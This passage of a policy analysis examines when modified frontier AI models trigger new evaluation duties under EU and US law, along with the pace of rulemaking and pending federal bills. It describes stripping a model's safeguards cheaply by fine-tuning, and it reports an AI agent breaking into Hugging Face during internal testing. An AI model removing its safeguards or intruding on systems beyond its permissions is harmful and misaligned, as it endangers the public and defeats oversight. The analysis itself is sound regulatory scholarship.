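| Alder | 25% | Below | Above |
| Birch | 42% | Above | Above |
| Cedar | 0.0001% | Below | Below |

If the original developer hasn't disclosed its compute and Alder can't estimate it, the threshold drops to a sixth of its former value and Alder becomes a provider, so Alder would have a strong reason to produce an estimate.

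Using estimates creates another difficulty because the Commission accepts a 30 per cent error margin. If the estimate for the original model is 6 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be between 4.2 and 7.8 × 10²⁵, and a third of it between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10²⁵. Alder's and Birch's modifications both fall within the latter range.

When a systemic-risk model is involved, Alder must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded. If Alder had used a further 0.6 × 10²⁵ that way, it would exceed the threshold. It does not have to count compute used for evaluations or for training separate reward models. The guidelines contain no express rule for successive modifications, so Alder might try to stay under the threshold by making two changes of 1.5 × 10²⁵ a few months apart. The Commission would probably add them together, since its annex refers to cumulative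 compute.

Oddly, a modifier can also push a model past the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities and apparently still not be a provider. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵, but the modifier has used less than a third of the original compute.

Cedar's change is the most worrying of the three, yet it used less than one 300,000th of the compute needed to reach the threshold. It might have needed even less. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for under 20 cents. If the safeguard is a separate filter, a firm that runs the model itself can leave it out.

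A trigger based on the hacking score could also miss Cedar's change. If the evaluator runs the 100 tasks with safeguards off, the model solves 37 both before and after the change, even though Cedar has made this existing ability available to people the model used to refuse.

If Cedar had fine-tuned the model through the developer's own online service, the Commission might treat the developer as the one making the change, because it considers who controls the weights, and the developer's continuing duties would then apply. The gap mainly concerns models that anyone can download. For those, the Commission seems to rely on the original provider. It drew the line at modifications whose effects that provider could no longer foresee, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Any developer that publishes its weights should expect someone to strip the safeguards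 and can test a stripped version before release, but nobody has a duty to test the model Cedar actually sells.

### Room to depart from the line

The Commission could probably treat Cedar as a provider anyway. Its main test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indicator. The guidelines also call for case-by-case assessment. Removing the safeguards from a model that can break into hospital networks changes the risk on any ordinary reading. Because EU institutions must justify departures from their published policies, the Commission would have to give reasons and apply the same treatment to other firms that strip safeguards.

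Cedar could argue that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a clear assurance. It is firmer than the guidelines, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The argument is weak because the same page repeats that each case needs its own assessment. The FAQ would be more useful in contesting a fine. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a firm that relied on the Commission's own number has a fair case that it was not negligent.

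Birch might want the Commission to depart from the line in the other direction. If Birch's extra training had only improved the model's Finnish and Estonian, Birch could accept that it used 42 per cent of the original compute and still deny that the change was significant. The Commission would have to consider that argument, because it has said that a modifier becomes a provider *only* if the change is significant.

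The Court of Justice could ignore the Commission's threshold of one third of the original compute. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Court could decide that a firm selling a materially different model under its own brand fits that definition, whatever compute it used. It would probably defer more to the Commission on the technical prediction that using a third of the original compute usually changes a model significantly, but that prediction doesn't settle what "provider" means.

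### "Substantially modified" in American law

SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

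The developer first decides, by its own criterion, whether a modified model must be evaluated again. One company could promise a report whenever its model solves five more tasks. Another could promise one for each new model name, and could then make large changes under the same name without owing a report under its own promise. The Attorney General could argue that such a change was "substantial" under the statute regardless of the company's framework, and a court would have to decide what the word means.

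A substantial modification also triggers only a report under SB 53, so the developer's framework still determines whether anyone runs the 100 tasks again.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach, except that the state's regulator could use its rulemaking power to say what counts as substantial.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decide when a modified model must be evaluated again. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to issue criteria for substantial modifications through notice and comment. Developers would still describe their own process for applying the criteria. Representative Trahan's office says the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The federal criteria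 could therefore displace the ones developers now write for themselves.

The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", such as releasing the weights, adding a feature or allowing customers to fine-tune the model. The change must also be one that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition covers the web browser in March and probably the relaxed filter in April. February's extra training fits less clearly, because the developer deployed the model in the same way as before. Yet the bill's definition of a frontier model lists fine-tuning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that its drafters thought retraining could count as one.

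The second half of the definition is circular, because a developer would need to know whether a change requires a risk assessment before it could know whether the change was substantial. The Under Secretary's criteria could fix this, for example by listing changes that always require an assessment. Developers would want a clear list, because the bill's penalties can reach $1 million for each day a violation continues.

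The same phrase would have much heavier consequences under the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before deployment "following substantial modifications". Each review could take 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA, and would presumably define "substantial modifications" in them.

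When Representative Gottheimer announced the proposal in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described it as requiring reviews "before new versions are released". If every new version required a review, a developer that releases a version every month would be under review all year.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, leaves more to Congress. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Energy Secretary could change that definition only if Congress approved the new one by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The definition determines which systems need testing, but not when a tested system has changed enough to need testing again.

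| Instrument | Trigger | Consequence | Who defines the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Over a third of original compute, for downstream firms | Modifier becomes a provider | Commission, by revising its guidelines |
| EU Code of Practice | Material change to the case for accepting the risk | New risk assessment and report | Code's general test, applied by the signatory |
| SB 53 | Substantial modification | New report | Each large developer, in its framework |
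| RAISE Act | Substantial modification | New report | Each large developer, subject to state rules |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Substantial modification | New report | Under Secretary of Commerce, by notice and comment |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Substantial modification | NSA review | Probably the Commerce Department, by regulation |

American laws may also treat downstream firms more strictly than the Commission does. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count both original training and later fine-tuning towards the compute that defines a frontier model. The model that Alder, Birch and Cedar modified used too little compute to qualify, since even Birch's version took only 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total. But if Cedar had stripped the safeguards from a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it might have "trained" a frontier model under a literal reading of these laws, although it contributed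 almost none of the compute. On that reading, a two-person start-up could owe a transparency report for an afternoon of fine-tuning. Cedar would argue that the legislature meant the company that did the original training.

### Changes to nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. An American nuclear plant's licence rests on a long safety analysis, but its owner regularly replaces pumps and revises procedures. Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, the owner may make a change without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless it alters the licence's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. For instance, the owner needs approval for a change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or make a new type of accident possible. The owner must record its reasoning and report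 its changes at least every two years, and NRC inspectors review some of the records.

"More than minimal" is as vague as "substantial", so the industry wrote guidance, NEI 96-07, which the NRC endorsed in 2000. An increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident is generally minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit. If the dose is 50 units and the limit is 250, the owner can add up to 20 units. Following the guidance is an accepted way to comply, but an owner can use another method if it can defend that method.

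An AI regulator could divide the work the same way. The developer would decide whether each update met published criteria for re-evaluation, record why, and regularly send the regulator a list of these decisions. Inspectors could then compare the list with the model's behaviour. SB 53 already lets developers make the first decision, but it has no common criteria or inspectors.

The same arithmetic works poorly for AI models. A model that solves 30 tasks under a limit of 40 would be allowed to gain one task. The standard error of a score of 30 is about 4.6 points, so the developer couldn't tell whether the model had gained one. A plant owner also compares each change with a detailed safety analysis that the NRC reviewed when it licensed the plant. No American agency has licensed a frontier model, so a developer would compare its update with a document that it wrote and approved itself.

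The nuclear industry also shows the risk of letting the owner decide first. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, after concluding under 50.59 that the design changes did not need full prior approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in many others. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing problems in the company's evaluation when the agency inspected the records.

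### Changes to medical software

Medical software changes more often than a reactor does, which makes the FDA's approach more useful for AI. For many devices, a manufacturer needs new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance from 2017 breaks this test into a series of questions about software changes. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, generally needs no new submission, but one is required if a change creates a new risk of serious harm that the cleared device did not adequately control. The manufacturer documents its answers, and the FDA can disagree later.

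These questions would catch Cedar because they concern the effect of a change rather than its size. An AI version could exempt an update that only tightened a filter but require a new evaluation for one that loosened it.

In 2022 Congress also allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they might have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

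A plan for the 37-task model might allow monthly retraining on three conditions: the developer repeats the 100 tasks each time with the same software and number of attempts, the model solves no more than 40, and its safeguards still block a fixed set of dangerous requests. A new version that solved 45 tasks would go back to the regulator. The developer would know in advance which updates it could release immediately.

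The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. If the provider set out a change in advance and the initial assessment covered it, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification. The Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

The FDA can authorise a plan because it already decides whether a medical device may be sold, a power that no federal agency clearly has over AI models. Medical devices also have a stated purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, so the manufacturer knows what to test. A general-purpose model may acquire an ability that nobody anticipated when writing the plan. Retraining on scientific data could leave the hacking score at 37 but make the model much better at designing pathogens. A plan for a frontier model would therefore need tests for several kinds of danger, and an expiry date so that the regulator could add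 new tests.

### The 20 per cent threshold for power plants

In *New York v. EPA* (2006), a court rejected a numerical threshold for modifications. Under the Clean Air Act, an existing plant may need a permit and modern pollution controls if its owner modifies it. Congress defined a modification as "any physical change" or change in operation that increases emissions. In 2003 EPA exempted the replacement of equipment with a functional equivalent if the cost was no more than 20 per cent of the whole unit's replacement value and the plant met certain other conditions. The owner of a unit that would cost $1 billion to replace could therefore spend up to $200 million on replacement parts without triggering these requirements, even if the plant then ran for longer and polluted more.

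EPA wanted the exemption to give companies a clear answer before they started work. New York, other states and environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down. The court reasoned that Congress had covered "any" change, so EPA could not exclude changes that increased emissions just because they were cheap enough. EPA went back to judging case by case whether work was routine maintenance, which gave companies much less certainty.

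The Commission's threshold has a weakness similar to EPA's. It measures compute although the Act is about systemic risk, much as EPA measured dollars although Congress cared about pollution. If a future American statute required a new evaluation after "any change that increases catastrophic risk", a regulator that exempted every change using less than a third of the original compute would probably lose in court.

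The precedent applies less strongly to current laws and bills. The word "substantial" allows a threshold, which "any" does not, and the FRONTIER Act would expressly direct the Under Secretary to write the criteria. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would respect that delegation within its limits. The AI Act has no equivalent of "any" either, and the Commission's main test already includes a change in systemic risk.

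Even under a statute that used the word "substantial", compute alone would be a poor test, because a regulator would struggle to explain why Alder's scientific retraining might matter more than Cedar's removal of every safeguard. The regulator could keep a compute line for large retraining and add a separate trigger for any change that weakens a safeguard or gives the model new tools. Developers would object that they adjust filters every week, so the regulator could let them make small adjustments under an approved plan and require the full 100 tasks only when a quick test showed that the model had started to answer requests it used to refuse.

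## Whether formal rulemaking can keep pace with frontier models

Whoever decides when a modified model needs a new test will have to revise the criteria as models change, as will whoever sets the 100 tasks and the limit of 40. Supporters of informal standards argue that formal rulemaking is too slow to keep up. The evidence supports them on the first version of a contested rule, but less so on later updates, which some agencies issue every year and complete within months.

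### How long US rules take

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in a 2009 study that 16 rules took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. GAO picked the rules as case studies, so the average is a poor guide to rules in general. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger regulation, analysed a far larger set of government records in 2016 and found an average of about 2.4 years for economically significant rules.

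The legal minimum is much shorter. Section 553 sets no minimum comment period and requires only 30 days between the final rule and its effect. Presidents and Congress have added steps for important rules:

- The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule before the agency proposes it, and another 90 before the agency issues it.
- An executive order from 1993 asks agencies to allow at least 60 days for comments in most cases.
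- A major rule, usually one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, must normally wait 60 days so that Congress can consider it.

If every step takes its full time, the total is 300 days, not counting the time officials need to write the proposal and answer comments. Most of a four-year rulemaking therefore goes to research, drafting, answering comments and negotiating inside the government.

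Scholars disagree about whether procedural requirements make rulemaking slow. Many administrative lawyers believe that courts and presidents have added so many requirements that rulemaking has "ossified". Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this in 2012 using Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990, and found only weak and mixed evidence. Richard Pierce, a law professor, replied that most such rules are routine, and that the burden falls on the few expensive, disputed rules that companies are likely to challenge in court. Both could be right, and rules on AI evaluations could be of either kind. The first would almost certainly be disputed, because it would affect some of the world's richest companies, but a rule replacing ten leaked tasks two years later might be routine.

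Medicare, the public health programme for older Americans, shows how quickly regulators can update a rule. Each summer its administrators propose the next year's fees for doctors. They take comments and publish a final rule about four months later, in time for the fees to change on 1 January. The rule is long and technical, and a great deal of money depends on it, but the administrators finish on time because they have a fixed calendar, a large staff and decades of practice.

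An AI agency could revise its benchmark every year in the same way, but CAISI, with about $10 million a year, is far too small to do that now. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment.

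Congress often sets deadlines to speed up agencies, but this doesn't always work. In March 2022 it ordered CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. CISA had two years to propose a rule and 18 more months to finish it. It published the proposal in April 2024 and missed the final deadline in October 2025. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that four years after the law passed, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Rulemaking, formal or informal, also could not produce a sound test before someone has worked out how to measure the danger. The same paper warns that the main requirements of a proposed federal framework for frontier AI depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet.

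An election can also halt a slow rulemaking before it is finished. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. The proposal was meant to carry out an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Commerce never issued a final rule.

### How quickly the leading model changes

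Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In 2026 it found that the top model on this index had changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, about six models would lead the index during a 300-day rulemaking, and about 30 during a four-year one.

This comparison makes rulemaking look worse than it is, because a rule doesn't go out of date whenever a new model takes the lead. If the limit is 40 tasks and the new leader solves 60, the rule still works as the agency intended. The agency needs to revise the rule when the test stops measuring the danger, for example because the tasks have leaked into training data or because models have learned a kind of attack that none of the 100 tasks covers. Developers found such leaks in SWE-bench Verified,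 but Epoch's figure doesn't measure how often tests fail in these ways.

The parts of an evaluation standard also go out of date at different rates. Individual tasks may last a few months, and the choice of which software tools and how many attempts to allow the model may last perhaps a year. A legal duty to test a model for hacking ability before releasing it could last for decades. The slowness of rulemaking is therefore a strong argument against writing specific tasks into formal rules, but a weak one against including the duty to test.

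### Why companies follow guidance

Agencies can issue guidance faster than rules, but critics complain that companies have to obey it even though it isn't legally binding. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, examined that complaint in a 2017 report for ACUS, the advisory body on agency procedure. He interviewed 135 people from regulated fields such as drugs, air pollution and banking, including agency officials, industry lawyers and executives, and members of campaign groups.

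He found four main reasons why companies follow guidance that does not legally bind them:

- They need the agency's approval to sell a product or receive a payment, and following the guidance is the quickest way to get it.
- They deal with the same officials year after year and want to keep their goodwill.
- Their own compliance staff argue for following it.
- They fear an enforcement case, which can cost more than obeying even if the company wins.

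Parrillo did not interview a random sample, so his study is better evidence of why companies comply than of how often they do. It still helps to predict where informal AI standards will have the most force. The first reason for complying is formally absent because no US statute requires approval before a developer releases a model, but the second is present because the leading developers work with CAISI all the time. If Congress required federal approval before release, the first reason would become very strong, and developers would have much more to lose than they do today by ignoring the agency's informal 100-task test.

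Parrillo also found that officials who apply guidance rigidly are often not acting in bad faith. Reviewing a company's request for an exception takes staff time, and when officials grant one, competitors ask for the same treatment. An AI agency with few evaluators might refuse every model above 40 tasks because it has nobody to read the developers' evidence. Under *McLouth*, a court could then treat its guidance as a rule. A staff shortage would therefore slow formal rulemaking and also make the informal alternative harder to defend in court.

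### The delay of the EU's high-risk duties

The EU's experience suggests that standards written outside government are not always faster. The AI Act originally applied most of its duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Companies expected to meet them by following harmonised standards, but the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

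The Commission wanted the duties to begin once standards or other support were available, with a final date in case they never arrived. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, 16 months later than originally planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules, a year later than planned. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

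In this case the technical standards were not ready when the binding duties were. Companies could have shown compliance in another way, but legislators were unwilling to enforce the duties while companies had no recognised method of meeting them, so the delay in the private committees also delayed the law.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties rely on the Code of Practice, which its drafters finished in less than a year, partly because they let signatories set the pass marks. A harmonised standard with a fixed test and a limit of 40 would have taken longer to agree.

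### Good cause and interim final rules

US law offers several faster routes to a binding standard. One is in section 553, which lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause" when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". GAO reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, most often citing good cause.

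Courts closely examine an agency's claim that it had good cause for skipping notice. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the Federal Communications Commission had tightened the rules for a subsidised telephone captioning service without notice, saying that the fund behind it might run out. The D.C. Circuit found no evidence that this was about to happen and rejected the claim of an emergency. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), by contrast, the Supreme Court accepted good cause for a rule requiring COVID-19 vaccination of staff at health facilities, because the government wanted the rule in place before winter. The Court accepted this even though the government had taken two months to write the rule.

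An AI agency could probably show good cause for skipping public comment if tests revealed that several models about to be released could break into hospital networks without help. It would need to describe the evidence and act promptly. A general statement that AI develops quickly would probably fail, because it would apply to every AI rule and so eliminate the comment requirement for all of them.

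An agency that has good cause usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court held that comments collected this way can satisfy the law for the final rule that follows. However, developers have to comply before anyone considers their objections, and GAO found that agencies did not always respond to the comments they had invited.

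Commerce used an interim final rule for its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world. It also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce did not have to show good cause, because Congress has exempted export controls from notice and comment. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the requirements, and could send comments until the same day. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and told officials not to enforce it.

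The episode shows how quickly the government can produce a detailed, binding standard for frontier models when it has statutory power and no duty to consult first. The next administration could drop the framework just as quickly. If the rule had gone through full notice and comment, the agency could still have repealed it, but would normally have had to propose the repeal, take comments and explain itself in court. Developers that spend months adapting to a standard may value that protection more than speed. Commerce still issues interim rules, including one on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau and colleagues report.

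### A fixed duty with a changeable test

An agency can also split the standard between a legislative rule and guidance. The rule would contain the lasting part, such as the duty to show that a model can't break into a hospital network. The guidance would list the 100 tasks as one accepted way to show this. The agency would go through notice and comment once, for the duty, and could then replace leaked tasks within days.

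Fathom (2026), the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813, praises the federal FRONTIER Act for a similar division. The bill sets one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets licensed private verifiers improve their own test methods. Fathom has promoted this model for years and is not a neutral judge of it, but its reasoning is sound for the parts of a test that change every few months.

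The division makes enforcement harder for the agency, which could not rely on a score of 52 alone and would have to prove that the model can attack a hospital. The agency could reduce this burden of proof by writing the test's legal effect into the rule itself. The rule might presume that a model scoring above the published limit of 40 is dangerous unless the developer shows otherwise. Under *Hoctor*, a court would then probably not let the agency change that limit by guidance alone, though the agency could more easily leave the test's tasks to guidance.

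In the EU, the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold and some other parts by delegated act, after consulting experts from the member states. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. This is much faster than amending the Act. The legislature granted the power for five years at first, and the Commission can't use it to add essential duties, such as a licence for every model. The Commission can also designate a single model as having systemic risk without a delegated act, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, even if the model's training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

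### Who would set the standards under the federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to divide the work between statute, rule and guidance. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June 2026, relies on guidance the most. CAISI would write voluntary guidelines and security standards and license the private verifiers that audit large developers, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The verifiers would apply the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" rather than any test score. The phrase is among the definitions in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

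The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Each very large developer would have to keep a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

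Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's agreement. Her version would keep stricter state laws in force, while the original would have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. According to Hashim and colleagues, it remains the least prescriptive of the three leading bills and contains no binding federal safety standards.

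The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, would give the government the most technical work. Federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also require a company to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that required developers to get approval before each release, but private verifiers would do the testing. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would look for model capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

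| Bill | Who sets the standards | Who tests or audits | Power over release | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, as voluntary guidelines | Licensed private verifiers | None in Mondaq's summary | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developers in their frameworks, under a general statutory standard | Licensed private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | Original in committee; revision outlined in November |
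| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers | Approval required before release | Announced by Senator Schiff |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department, by regulation | NSA | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | In committee |

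### Deadlines, delay and judicial review

The 180-day deadline in the original FRONTIER Act covers three sets of rules, including the criteria for modified models and for licensing verifiers. The agency would have to finish notice and comment on all three in half the time taken by the fastest of the 16 rules GAO studied. It could meet the deadline only if the White House reviewed the drafts quickly and the comment period was short. A new agency that still had to hire most of its staff would probably be late.

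Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has an even shorter deadline. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Quick drafting can leave gaps like this, which public comments are meant to catch.

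SAFE would allow more time, with most of its requirements taking effect 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, most of it would apply from January 2029, and at the recent rate about 11 models would have led Epoch's index in the meantime. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, so during those 18 months the government could halt a model before publishing the standards for judging it. Anthropic was in much the same position when it received the export order in June 2026.

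The bills also differ on whether a developer can release its model when the government's review is late. Under the American AI Security Act, it could do so if the government failed to finish the NSA review in time, MeriTalk reports. That protects companies from an understaffed reviewer, but a dangerous model could reach the public before the government has tested it. Under a licence like MONITOR's, the developer has to wait, as McLouth Steel did for years, unless the statute automatically approves applications when the government misses its deadline.

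Anthropic's draft bill gives judges the largest role. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. A judge would review the government's evidence before the order took effect, a review Anthropic could not obtain in June. But the high threshold would leave the government without a remedy for a model that was likely to cause, say, $500 million in damage.

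The FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR bills instead let officials decide first. Unless the final texts provide otherwise, a developer could then challenge a final order in court under the Administrative Procedure Act and ask the court to suspend the order during the case. The same would apply to a final Commerce decision under the American AI Security Act, though the NSA would presumably rely on classified evidence that the developer could not see. Under the Great American AI Act, a developer would have little to challenge in a voluntary guideline, but a verifier that lost its licence could sue. The sponsors of SAFE promise "due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but the phrase will mean little until the text specifies how soon a company gets a hearing.

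### The new Congress

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The original FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science in July. Saxena reported that Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress might combine the package into one bill for a vote in December. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

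Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will still need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require. President Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto a bill. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. SAFE is the only one of the three leading bills with a Republican sponsor.

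Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports and shutdown requirements, might attract majorities large enough to override a veto. He also suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass. A short provision of this kind could create a duty to test frontier models, but it would probably leave the tasks, the limit and the triggers to an agency. The agency would then have to choose between a rule and guidance.
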